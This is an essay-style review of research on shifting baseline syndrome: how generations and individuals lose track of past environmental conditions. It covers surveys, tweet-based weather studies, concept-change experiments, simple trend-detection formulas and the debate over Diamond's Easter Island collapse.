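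People who had known the area longer scored higher, but age did not predict scores. In the statistical model, scores were about 1.7% lower for each year later that a person first got to know the area. Someone who got to know it ten years later than an otherwise similar person would score about 16% lower (1 − e^(−0.17)). On just the five questions about the past, the ten-year difference would be about 21%. Education, interest in nature and longer visits to natural areas were associated with higher scores.

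A 55-year-old man told the interviewers that the land had always been empty of nature and people, and that this was why the city had built on it. A 69-year-old woman's memories of the old swamp included pickling the wild duck eggs that her husband used to collect there. Both were old enough to have known the marsh, but only the woman seems to have had anything to do with it.

People who had lived in or visited the old town often knew less than others about the present environment. Some told the interviewers that they had no reason to go back once the farms, factories and friends had gone. So their knowledge of the past did not necessarily help them much in judging how far nature had recovered.

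People who got environmental information from television, which is state-run, knew less about the past. One interviewee had heard on television that the river had never been seriously polluted this century, which is untrue. A wrong baseline can therefore come from misinformation as well as from a failure to pass on memories. The survey's answer key also came from official documents, which is a related weakness, although Gao and colleagues say no better data were available.

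Most respondents judged the trends in green space, water quality and fish species correctly. This does not necessarily count against the theory, because the correct answer depended on when a person had arrived. The researchers put the turning point from decline to improvement at 2009. People who arrived later were correct if they said that things had improved, while those who arrived earlier had to say that things had worsened and then improved. A newcomer could therefore show generational amnesia by being right about the trend in fish without knowing that the river once held 79 species.

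Some people who had been present before 2009 said only that things had improved. Gao and colleagues classify this as personal amnesia. These people may have forgotten the decline, or they may have answered with the last ten years in mind.

### Medicinal plants in northeastern Brazil

Researchers who study how people use plants have often found that the young know less than the old. Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, reviewed 84 such studies and found evidence of the syndrome in 54% of them. Their standard was fairly low, since a study qualified if younger people knew less and a resident or researcher mentioned, usually as an anecdote, that plants were becoming scarce. Hanazaki and colleagues warn that older people will tend to know more about plants even where neither the plants nor the culture has changed, because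 learning takes time.

Fernandes da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, compared two rural communities in the state of Pernambuco. One lies beside a forest degraded by fires, logging and firewood collection. The other lies beside 84 hectares of forest that a sugar company guards against fire and illegal hunting. If degradation causes baselines to shift, the gap between young and old should have been wider in the community beside the degraded forest.

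The researchers asked 88 people in the degraded area and 130 in the guarded one to list the woody medicinal plants they knew. In both places, some older groups listed more plants than some younger ones, but degradation did not appear to affect the size of the gap. In a second round of interviews, people said whether each of the ten most familiar native plants had become more available, become less available or stayed the same since their childhood or their first contact with it. The answers did not differ significantly by age in either community (p = 0.34 in the degraded area and 0.76 in the guarded one).

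Fernandes da Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of the forest has survived, perhaps because elders pass it on. They also note that the ten plants are common in residents' orchards, so residents would know them even if the forest declined.

But the second question has a more basic problem, because each person compared the present with their own childhood. If a woman of 80 and a man of 20 both answer "less", she is describing a change since about 1950 and he is describing one since about 2010. If a plant has declined steadily, both are right, but he may still not know how common it was in 1950. So equal answers to this question cannot show that the syndrome is absent, and neither can the equal losses that the three fisheries scientists reported.

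The study compared only two communities, which differ in many ways besides the state of their forests, and the paper describes the work as exploratory. It is still useful as a counterexample to the assumption that more damage to nature always means a wider gap between generations.

### Seventy-three studies counted together

For a 2024 synthesis, Soga and Gaston looked for quantitative studies, published by March 2023, that related people's age or years of experience to how they saw the environment. They found 73 studies from 30 countries. Four of these measured two kinds of perception, so the synthesis covers 77 measures.

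The studies differed too much for the authors to calculate an average effect, so they used vote counting, in which each measure gets one vote based on the direction of its result. A measure counted as a vote for older people if they had the higher baseline or saw more change, however small the difference and whether or not it was statistically significant. If a measure included several results, at least about 70% had to point the same way, or the authors recorded it as unclear or conflicting.

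| Subject | Measures | Older people higher | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources, mainly fish | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Older people had higher baselines in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, or 86%. If age made no difference, they would have had higher baselines in about 32, and a split of 55 to 9 would almost never happen by chance. Including the 13 unclear measures in the total lowers the share to 71%.

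The evidence is much more consistent for fish than for climate. Older people had higher baselines in 22 of 23 measures on natural resources. For climate change, they had higher baselines in 24 of the 31 clear measures, or 57% of all 42 when the 11 unclear ones are included. Soga and Gaston suggest that fish stocks may have declined more sharply, and that farmers in poor countries, who supplied most of the climate data, notice changes in the weather at any age because their crops depend on it.

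They also suspect publication bias. Researchers who study fishers often set out to find differences between generations, and may not have published when they found none. Climate researchers more often recorded age as one variable among many, so finding no effect of age would not have stopped them from publishing. If that is right, the climate figures may be more trustworthy, even though they are less impressive.

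Publication bias could hardly explain the whole result. The overall split would lose statistical significance only if researchers had left unpublished about 27 measures in which younger people had the higher baseline, and none in which older people did. But the significance test only rules out chance. If older people name more losses simply because they have lived longer, that will bias nearly every study in the same direction, and adding more studies will not correct it.

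Vote counting also gives a small, careless survey the same weight as a large, careful one. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, the studies averaged 2.0. Only about one in six justified its sample size, and none compared participants with those who declined. About half considered whether any other factor, such as gender, might explain a difference between age groups.

Many of the measures capture baselines only indirectly. Some researchers asked what state of nature people regard as normal or healthy, while others asked how much nature had changed. Soga and Gaston included both kinds of question and acknowledge that the second is less direct. When a 60-year-old farmer reports more change in rainfall than a 25-year-old, the two may be describing different periods and still agree about how much rain a good year should bring.

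Older people may also exaggerate how much nature has declined. Most of the studies had no detailed record of past conditions, so Soga and Gaston could not check for memory illusions. They argue that these are unlikely to matter much, because almost all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. That makes it unlikely that older people imagined the declines, but they could still have overstated them.

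All 73 studies compared people of different ages at a single time. Suppose that 25-year-old fishers in a village can name two depleted species and 65-year-olds can name ten. Today's young fishers may never learn about the other eight, or they may learn about them by 65, as earlier generations did, in which case no knowledge is being lost. To find out, researchers would have to return decades later, or repeat an old survey with people who are now the age its respondents were then. Soga and Gaston found no study that had followed baselines over time.

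The people in the studies are not typical of the world's population either. Fishers, farmers and others who live directly off the land or sea supplied 60 of the 77 measures. They have strong reasons to notice changes in nature, so city dwellers might know even less about the past. But city dwellers may also have learned about vanished wildlife from books and television, without meeting an older person who saw it.

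### How large the gap is

Soga and Gaston could not calculate an average difference between generations. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought water had become dirtier and scarcer was over 70% lower among the young than among the old. Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation named over 80% fewer depleted bottom-dwelling species than the oldest. Other studies found much smaller differences, and a few, including one of households in southwestern Nigeria, found almost none.

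Young fishers named about 80% fewer depleted species than old fishers in the Gulf of California, and between 74% and 84% fewer in Arraial do Cabo. The number of species a person can list grows with every year spent at sea, so these figures don't show that each generation's expectations are 80% lower than those of the last. Nobody has worked out how much of the difference would remain after allowing for years at sea.

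Younger and less experienced people usually know less about how nature used to be, especially where they fish for a living. The difference ranges from very large, as with the Yangtze paddlefish, to negligible, as among England's bird managers. There is much less evidence that younger people also accept a poorer state of nature, because few researchers have asked them what they would consider good enough. Jones and colleagues found signs of this for three British bird species, but in interviews, bird managers showed no significant difference in the numbers they thought they should aim for.

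## How quickly one person's sense of normal changes

Evidence about the weather suggests that one person's sense of normal can change within a few years, whereas in Pauly's essay a baseline lasts a whole career and changes only when a newcomer takes over. Weather is convenient to study because everyone experiences it, people discuss it constantly, and thermometers provide an independent record.

### Two billion tweets

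For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion geolocated tweets posted by about 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a tweet as being about weather if it contained any word from a fixed list, and checked this method by reading 6,000 tweets.

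They then matched the tweets with temperatures for each county and week. They calculated how far each week's temperature in later years departed from the county's 1981–1990 average for the same week of the year, a difference called an anomaly. Warming has been uneven, so a county's Marches might have become much milder while its Novembers stayed the same. This unevenness let the researchers compare people's reactions to the same anomaly where it was new and where it had become familiar.

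They measured how remarkable a temperature was by the number of weather tweets it prompted. Their statistical model allowed for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, each state's seasons and changes from year to year.

People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season. But in counties that had been warmer than the reference over the previous five years, people commented less on warm weather and more on cold weather than people in other counties did. Where recent years had been cooler, the pattern reversed.

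To find out how long this adjustment took, the researchers used each county's temperatures over the preceding 15 years. In the coldest quarter of their data, a week 3 °C below the reference prompted extra comment at first, but no longer did so once a county had had such cold for more than five years in a row. Weather from two to eight years earlier accounted for the change, and weather from two to four years earlier had the largest effect.

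The increase in comments about hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though the estimates were less precise. When the researchers also included dry heat, the effect was smaller and much less certain. They suggest that humidity makes heat more unpleasant, or that air conditioning protects people in hot states such as Texas and Arizona.

### Less comment but no less discomfort

People might stop remarking on cold weeks because they have bought better coats and no longer mind, or because they still mind but are no longer surprised. To find out which, Moore and colleagues used two standard tools that score positive and negative language to measure the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Mood was worse in extreme cold and extreme humid heat, even after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the weather. Moore said in Kerlin's *USA: Tweets tell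 scientists how quickly we normalize unusual weather* that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it". The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heated water.

This is the more troubling part of the result because it means people can get used to a condition without being any better off in it. According to *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* (2025), suicide rates and visits to emergency departments also suggest that people are not adapting to rising temperatures.

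People do seem to adapt somewhat over longer periods. *Adaptation cannot keep pace with projected temperature increase* (2023) reports that heat lowers well-being, but that the temperature people find hot, and how much it bothers them, vary from place to place. Buildings and habits that suit a hot climate may take generations to develop. Moore and colleagues could have missed a slow or modest improvement, because they looked back only 15 years and the words in a tweet are a crude measure of how someone feels.

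### What silence on Twitter means

A person living through a fifth freezing March may know that Marches used to be milder but have nothing new to say about it. If so, the number of tweets about the weather measures what people find worth mentioning, which can change faster than what they believe.

Boredom with warm weather would make people tweet less about warmth, but it wouldn't explain why people in recently warmed counties tweeted more about cold. Their point of comparison seems to have moved. This doesn't show personal amnesia, however, because nobody asked these Twitter users what they remembered.

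The data have other limits. People who attach their location to tweets are unlikely to be typical of the population. With less than three years of tweets, the researchers mostly compared counties with different temperature histories, and a county's history differs from that of a resident who has just moved there. They looked back only 15 years, so their estimate of the adjustment could not show any lasting influence of childhood winters. News coverage may also have influenced what people tweeted about, although media organisations sent fewer than 5% of the tweets in a sample. The study covered only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may get used to storms, floods and fires less easily.

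*Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (2023) reports a survey of 1,605 people. Those who had experienced more record-breaking hot days rated the daytime heat of 2022 as worse compared with earlier years. The effect was small, less than 0.01 of a point on a five-point scale for each record day, and record days had no significant effect on belief in climate change. Still, a record depends on all past measurements, so news of one may give people a long baseline that they don't have to remember.

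Moore and colleagues did find that people in counties that were warm by the standard of the past few years were more likely to believe in climate change, even after allowing for how much the county had warmed since the 1980s. They describe this as an initial result from a simple analysis.

### Why people notice the rate and miss the total

Moore and colleagues turned their estimates into a formula. The baseline in year t is a weighted average of the temperatures two to eight years earlier:

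B(t) = w₂T(t − 2) + w₃T(t − 3) + … + w₈T(t − 8)

Here T is the temperature in a given year, and the weights w₂ to w₈ add up to 1. Each weight depends on how strongly weather from that many years ago reduced how much people commented on the same weather today.

Now suppose that the temperature rises steadily by r degrees a year. The temperature k years ago was lower than today's by rk. The baseline is therefore lower than today's temperature by r(2w₂ + 3w₃ + … + 8w₈). The part in brackets is the average lag, L, or how old the remembered weather is on average. The perceived anomaly is the difference between the temperature and the baseline:

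T(t) − B(t) = r × L

The perceived anomaly doesn't depend on the year t, so it stays the same however long the warming continues. If all seven years counted equally, the average lag would be five years. Recent years count more, so four years is a reasonable round figure. At 0.04 °C of warming a year, the perceived anomaly is 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 °C.

| Years since warming began | True change (°C) | Change in the baseline (°C) | Perceived anomaly (°C) |
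|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| 60, if warming stops in year 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

People with this kind of baseline perceive how fast conditions are changing, not how much they have changed in total. If the rate of warming doubled, the perceived anomaly would double to 0.32 °C. If warming stopped after 50 years, the perceived anomaly would disappear within eight years, and the climate would feel normal again even though it was still 2 °C warmer than at the start.

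If the temperature instead jumped by 2 °C in one year and stayed there, people would notice the full 2 °C for two years, and the feeling would then fade to nothing by the eighth. The total perceived anomaly would be the same as for the slow rise, 2 × 4 = 8 degree-years, but the slow rise spreads it over half a century. If people demand action only when the weather feels at least half a degree warmer than normal, they would have a few years to do so after the jump but would never reach that point during the slow rise.

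The result depends heavily on the lag. With a 30-year lag, the perceived anomaly would be 1.2 °C, which would be much harder to overlook. The estimate of two to eight years comes from weather, which people experience every day, and there is no particular reason to expect the same lag for groupers or sparrows. The general result requires only that the baseline follow conditions at some fixed lag.

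Real temperatures also fluctuate. Moore and colleagues applied their formula to 40 simulations of the United States climate in this century, assuming very high greenhouse gas emissions. In these simulations, 26% of years were cooler than the moving baseline. They conclude that the warming people notice may not be clearly distinguishable from zero. But in a stable climate about half of years would be cooler than the baseline, so anyone who kept count would see that about three years in four were warmer. Moore and colleagues also assume that people will keep adjusting for decades as they did in 2014–2016, even at temperatures beyond any in the data.

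A fixed baseline gives a very different impression. *Public Perception of Climate Change and the New Climate Dice* (2012) compares the weather to a die and argues that the public should recognise global warming once the die is loaded enough. Against the climate of 1951–1980, about 75% of summers over land in the most recent decade studied counted as hot, as if four or five of the die's six sides stood for a hot summer. People whose baseline moves would keep changing what they count as hot.

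Experts can run into the same problem if they choose a short reference period. *Decoding climate anomalies* (2026) uses the heatwave of August 2003 as an example. The heatwave looks extreme compared with a 30-year average, but most decision-makers would probably not call it extreme compared with the average for 2018–2022, because those years were hot and dry.

Something similar may have affected written history. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (2026) compares centuries of human accounts of extreme events with natural traces of the climate. The severity writers attributed to a drought or flood was related to earlier events of the same kind. This is consistent with writers using their memories as a baseline, but they may also have compared a disaster with recent years to stress how unexpected it was.

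### The same trend as temperatures or as ice

If people mainly notice the rate of change, they should see a trend more easily when it appears sudden. A lake is a natural way to test this because in any winter it either freezes or doesn't. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of their work, traces the idea partly to Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, which had not frozen over for several years in a row. Residents missed skating on it.

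In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. One group saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated both sets of data to have equally strong trends over time.

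Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the average ratings as 7.5 for the lake graph and 6.6 for the temperature graph. With records from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had risen more, although only those who saw the temperature graph had seen any temperatures.

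The main experiments had 799 participants in total. The groups' ratings differed by 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the temperatures about 61% of the time.

Liu and colleagues think yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden change. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, they asked participants whether they saw a point where the pattern shifted. SciCommBites reports that 73% saw one in the lake data and 56% in the temperatures. Those who saw the lake data also agreed more closely on the year of the shift. In both groups, people who saw a shift rated the impact of climate change higher.

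This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who already thought the impact was large may have been more likely to see a shift. The researchers accept that emotion and ease of understanding could also contribute. Participants had just read about the town's skating, so a lake without ice meant the end of something people enjoyed in a way that a line on a temperature graph did not.

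The participants saw 80 years of data at once, so fading memory cannot explain why the temperature trend seemed less serious. Even a complete record may make less of an impression if the change is smooth. But the difference was only about one point out of ten, and people who saw the temperatures were far from indifferent.

In real life, people may also get used to a lake without ice. Gupta, in *Cold hard truths on climate change*, describes Lake Champlain in Vermont, which used to freeze every winter but recently froze for the first time in seven years.

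### When the concept itself changes

Moore and colleagues studied what people find unusual, but people's standards for what counts as bad can also change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in stages to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. For the other students, the share stayed at 50%, and their judgments did not change.

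The researchers repeated the experiment with several variations.

| What students judged | What changed | Students | Effect on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether dots were blue | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | 21 | Widened |
| Whether dots were blue | The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | Widened |
| Whether dots were blue | The same, with instructions to be consistent and a cash bonus for some | 91 | Widened |
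| Whether dots were blue | The same fall, gradual for some and sudden for others | 37 | Widened in both cases |
| Whether dots were blue | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | 22 | Narrowed |
| Whether faces were threatening | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 48 | Widened |
| Whether to reject a research proposal | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | 84 | Widened |

Levari and colleagues are mainly interested in progress. If unethical research becomes rare and reviewers start rejecting proposals they would once have approved, the reviewers may not realise how much has improved. This lifting baseline may be one reason so many people believe the world is getting worse.

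When blue dots became more common, students stopped calling some dots blue that they had called blue before. If people judge harms in the same way, they will stop seeing the milder ones as harms when harms become frequent, and a decline will look smaller than it is. But this condition had only 22 students, who judged only colour. The researchers did not test what happens when threatening faces or unethical proposals become more common.

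A leading explanation, range-frequency theory, gives some reason to expect the effect to work in both directions. As *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes it, people judge something partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by how it ranks among recent examples. A dot in the middle of the range is about the 51st bluest when half of 100 dots are blue, but about the 7th bluest when only six are, so it looks bluer. As blue dots become common again, it should drop back down the ranking. Levari later supported the theory by finding that the effect shrank or disappeared when he also extended the blue end of the range, which kept the middling dots in the same relative position.

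The change may affect perception as well as the choice of a word. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) replicated the colour result in two experiments and also found that the mix of colours affected how alike colours looked to people who did not have to name them.

Results for social judgements are more mixed. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students in Germany whether various behaviours were part of a mental illness. As clear cases became rarer, the students' concept of mental illness widened slightly (p = 0.02). The researchers write that studies still need to test whether the concept would narrow if cases became more frequent.

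In another study, Devine and colleagues found that as thin bodies became more common in a series of pictures, young women became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published experiments, did not find a significant effect when it repeated this one with 201 women in 2024. It considers its result weak evidence against the effect, because few of the later pictures showed the ambiguous body sizes on which judgements were most likely to change.

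### What keeps a standard still

The gradual and sudden falls in blue dots had effects of about the same size. A moving average would predict this, despite the idea that slow change is especially easy to accept, because a standard can adjust to either kind of change given time. Levari and colleagues compared the first 200 dots with the last 200, and by then even the students who had experienced a sudden fall had seen hundreds of dots at the new frequency. A sudden change does have the advantage that people still judge by the old standard for a while before they adjust. With only 37 students in three groups, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between gradual and sudden change.

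Warnings and money didn't keep the students' concept of blue fixed, but telling people whether they were right had a strong effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, gave 51 people a similar task with and without feedback after each answer. As blue dots became rarer, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as the Harvard students had, but fewer with it.

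Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they answer "blue" and compensate by saying it more often. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying it. Such caution can make people miss real cases. In a simulated baggage check, people missed many more weapons when weapons were rare. Feedback stops people from judging only by what they have recently seen, but it doesn't guarantee a stable standard. Few people who look at a reef or a river get such feedback, though England's bird managers can get it from their long-running counts.

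There is more direct evidence that familiarity can soften moral standards. Raunak Pillai and colleagues (2023) texted 607 Americans news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the acts they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than ones they hadn't seen before. In six studies with 2,671 people, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, 2024) found that learning how common a behaviour is changes people's moral beliefs about it.

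Both results are closer than judgements of coloured dots to what happens when a harm spreads through a society. But Pillai and colleagues repeated reports of the same acts without making wrongdoing more frequent, and Deutchman and colleagues told people how common a behaviour was instead of having them experience it. Neither experiment followed people through a real decline lasting years, so it is uncertain how far their standards would fall or whether they would eventually stop falling.

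## Creeping normalcy and landscape amnesia

The geographer Jared Diamond used creeping normalcy to explain how whole societies overlook a decline. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, Diamond (2003) sorted failures of group decision-making into four stages. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try to solve it without success. Creeping normalcy is one reason a group may fail to perceive a problem.

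Diamond describes two other ways a problem can go unnoticed. Its cause may be invisible, as it was for the first colonists of Australia, who saw lush vegetation and couldn't tell that the soil beneath it held few nutrients. Or the people in charge may be far away, like the Seattle executives of a timber company with land in Montana, who may not realise that their forest has a weed problem. Diamond thinks a slow trend hidden by wide fluctuations is a more common reason than an invisible cause, and says politicians call such trends creeping normalcy.

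His main example is global warming. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last and a later one four degrees cooler, so it takes a long time to see that temperatures are rising. The trend given in the lecture, 0.17 degrees a year, is roughly ten times the real rate. He thinks the Maya of the Yucatán had the same difficulty seeing that their climate was getting drier, as did the medieval Norse in Greenland seeing that theirs was getting colder.

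Diamond claims both that fluctuations make it hard to tell whether this year is worse than last year, and that people's standard of what is normal slips because each year is only slightly worse. If fluctuations are the whole problem, people are drawing a reasonable conclusion from weak evidence, and more data will correct it. But people whose standard has slipped may have plenty of data and still see nothing wrong.

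The Greenland example doesn't clearly support either claim. The Norse died out there in the early fifteenth century, after about 450 years. Diamond's book *Collapse* broadly follows an interpretation in which social rigidity kept them from adapting to a colder climate and the end of trade with Scandinavia, according to a review in American Scientist (2005). They did not learn to live on fish, seals and whales as the Inuit did. But they may have known that the winters had got worse and still not adapted, in which case they failed at a later stage of Diamond's scheme.

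### The snow in Montana

In *Collapse* (2005), Diamond added the idea of landscape amnesia, in which people forget how different their surroundings looked decades ago because the scenery changed only a little each year. SuperSummary's study guide treats it as another form of creeping normalcy. Diamond's example comes from the summers he spent as a teenager in the 1950s in Montana's Big Hole Basin, where snow stayed on the mountains into midsummer. He did not return until 1998, when he was stunned to find the snow almost gone. Friends who had lived there all along were less aware of the change.

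Visitors to Montana's Glacier National Park have had similar shocks. Dan Fagre, a scientist at the US Geological Survey (USGS), told Montana Press that people who came in the 1960s or 1970s remember a huge glacier and return to find a little patch of ice.

These stories suggest that being away can help people remember how a landscape used to look, since a returning visitor compares two distant dates without the years in between to blur them. But the evidence about residents is limited, because Diamond had only the impressions of a few friends and Fagre was describing visitors. Visitors can also be wrong, since someone who knew only a few summers in the 1950s may have seen unusually snowy ones.

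Photographs help with both problems. According to USGS's *Repeat Photography Project*, the agency's scientists have rephotographed more than twenty of the park's glaciers from fixed viewpoints since 1997. They work only in late summer, when less winter snow remains to confuse the comparison. Forest-fire smoke stopped their work for weeks in at least four seasons. The most accessible glacier, Grinnell, has 23 pairs of photographs.

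### Noise, forgetting and turnover

A trend hidden by noise, a forgotten landscape and the turnover of generations can each occur without the other two.

A weather observer may record the temperature at one station every day for 15 years, without forgetting anything or being replaced, and still have too short a record to show whether the climate is warming. She would need more years of data, or data from more stations.

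When a glacier retreats by about the same distance every year, there is very little year-to-year variation to hide the trend. Yet a man who has looked at it from his kitchen for 40 years may still believe that it has always ended roughly where it does now. An old photograph might correct him, but more observations won't help much. His landscape amnesia is personal amnesia if he once noticed where the glacier used to end and then forgot, and change blindness if he never noticed.

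If a landowner fells an entire wood in one week, everyone nearby notices and remembers. But a child born there five years later grows up thinking of the place as open fields. This is generational amnesia, which can occur even when the change is not slow or noisy.

### How long noise can hide a trend

Suppose that a town's average temperature rises by b degrees a year, and that each year also departs from this trend at random, with a standard deviation of σ. An analyst can look for the trend by fitting a straight line through n years of readings. The uncertainty in the slope of that line, its standard error, is approximately

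SE = σ√(12/n³)

Statisticians get this by dividing σ by the square root of the sum of each year's squared distance from the middle year. For n consecutive years, that sum is about n³/12. By convention, researchers usually want an estimate at least two standard errors away from zero before they call it a trend. Setting b equal to 2σ√(12/n³) and rearranging gives

n³ = 48σ²/b²

If σ is 0.5 °C and b is 0.02 °C a year, n³ is 30,000 and n is about 31 years. By then the town has warmed by about 0.6 °C.

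The wait is so long because comparing one year with the next reveals almost nothing about the trend. With these numbers and normally distributed noise, this year has a 51% chance of being warmer than last year and an 80% chance of being warmer than the same town was 30 years ago.

| Yearly noise, σ (°C) | Trend, b (°C a year) | Years until the trend reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 11 |
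| 0.5 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 49 |
| 2.3 | 0.02 | 86 |

The last row has about as much noise as Diamond's imaginary run of summers, if he meant degrees Celsius. With that much noise, nobody could see a realistic rate of warming by watching one place for a lifetime.

Even 31 years often isn't enough, because the estimated slope varies by chance and will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. An analyst would need about 39 years for an 80% chance of finding the trend.

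The formula also assumes that each year's noise is independent of the last, but warm years often follow warm years, partly because oceans release heat slowly. Two similar years in a row therefore provide less evidence than two independent years would, and a run of warm years can look like a trend when there is none. If r is the correlation between one year's noise and the next, the squared standard error and n³ both grow by a factor of about (1 + r)/(1 − r). A correlation of 0.3 lengthens the wait from 31 years to about 38, and a correlation of 0.5 to about 45.

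Records shorten the wait because the years count from the first measurement. A newcomer who finds a 31-year temperature series in the town hall can detect the trend the same day. Someone with no records who clearly remembers only the last ten years will probably never detect it, however long they live there, because the standard error over ten years is 0.055 °C a year, nearly three times the trend. Moore and colleagues found that people compare the weather with only the past few years, which suggests that this limit on memory is realistic.

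Memory also adds noise. If a person remembers every year but is typically wrong by another 0.5 °C, the total variance doubles and the wait grows to 39 years. Records also let people average measurements from many weather stations. If that cuts the noise to 0.1 °C, 11 years are enough, as in the first row of the table. People can therefore detect warming in global averages long before the residents of any one town could be sure of it.

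High Country News' *On Mount Shasta a photographic record outlasts living memory* recommends using diaries, antique maps, old property deeds and even restaurant menus to counter environmental amnesia, but warns that such material may not last.

The threshold of two standard errors is a scientific convention, and a farmer can sensibly act on weaker evidence. The calculation shows when a careful observer could be fairly sure of a trend, but not when people will start to worry or whether they will still regard the old climate as normal once they know about the trend.

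### The last trees of Easter Island

Diamond's best-known case is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, a small and very remote island in the Pacific. Polynesians settled there around 1200 and later carved hundreds of giant stone statues. Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) cites an estimate that 15 million palms covered the island before the settlers arrived. In 1722 the first European visitors saw only grasses, shrubs and a few isolated trees.

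Diamond (1995), in *Easter's End*, asked what the islanders could have been thinking when they cut down the last palm. He suspected there had been no such dramatic moment. The forest shrank over decades, and trees grew back on abandoned gardens while people cleared others, so the change from one year to the next was hard to see. Only old people remembered anything different, and anyone who objected would have faced opposition from chiefs and carvers whose positions depended on felling more trees. Sketchplanations' *Who cut down the last tree* quotes him as saying that the trees became "fewer, smaller, and less important". Palms had lost their economic value long before somebody felled the last adult one.

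This account combines noise, generational amnesia and vested interests, and the vested interests could have caused the damage even if everyone had noticed it. Diamond offered the account as a conjecture, and the islanders left no record of what they thought about their trees.

PBS's *The Fate of Easter Island* says that the clearing began soon after settlement and was largely over by 1600. If 15 million palms disappeared at a steady pace over 400 years, the island lost 37,500 a year, and a person with 40 years of adult life would have seen a tenth of the original forest go. The first few generations could easily have overlooked that, but the last would have seen all the remaining 1.5 million trees disappear, on an island that people can walk across in an afternoon. Because a steady loss is most obvious at the end, Diamond's explanation requires the palms to have stopped mattering before then.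 The real pace and starting date are unknown, and some researchers think that people were present, perhaps intermittently, from about 800.

In his talk *How Societies Fail-And Sometimes Succeed*, Diamond (2005) said that the islanders felled their last tree in 1680. Left without wood for fishing canoes, he said, they turned to cannibalism, and the population fell by 90% in a few years.

### The evidence against a collapse

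A crash on that scale should have left traces in the DNA of later islanders, because the few survivors would have passed on only part of the population's genetic variety. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues looked for those traces in 15 islanders' remains held at a Paris museum (*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, 2024). Most or all of these people were probably born before the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population and smallpox helped reduce it to about 110.

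The researchers simulated many possible population histories and compared the genetic patterns each would produce with the real one. Histories in which only 10–50% of people survived a crash in the 1600s did not fit. The best fit was a small population that grew slowly from settlement until the 1860s, with no crash. This is strong evidence against Diamond's 90% decline but weaker evidence against a milder one, because the test put any decline that more than half the people survived in the same category as no decline.

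Archaeologists have also questioned whether the island ever had a large population. Supporters of the collapse theory have suggested that it peaked at about 15,000, while European visitors in the 1700s estimated between 1,500 and 3,000. The higher figure depends partly on how many rock gardens the island had. These were plots that farmers covered with stones to protect the soil. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, mapped the gardens from satellite images and found far fewer than earlier researchers had assumed, too few to feed that many people.

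Radiocarbon dates are harder to interpret. Researchers use the number of dated objects from each period as a rough guide to population size. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* fitted four hypotheses about the island's population to such dates. None of the fitted models supports a collapse before Europeans arrived, but the data could not show which hypothesis was right. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, also used radiocarbon dates but concluded that the population did decline. They linked the declines to the long-term effects of climate change on the food supply, which would make any collapse only partly the islanders' own doing.

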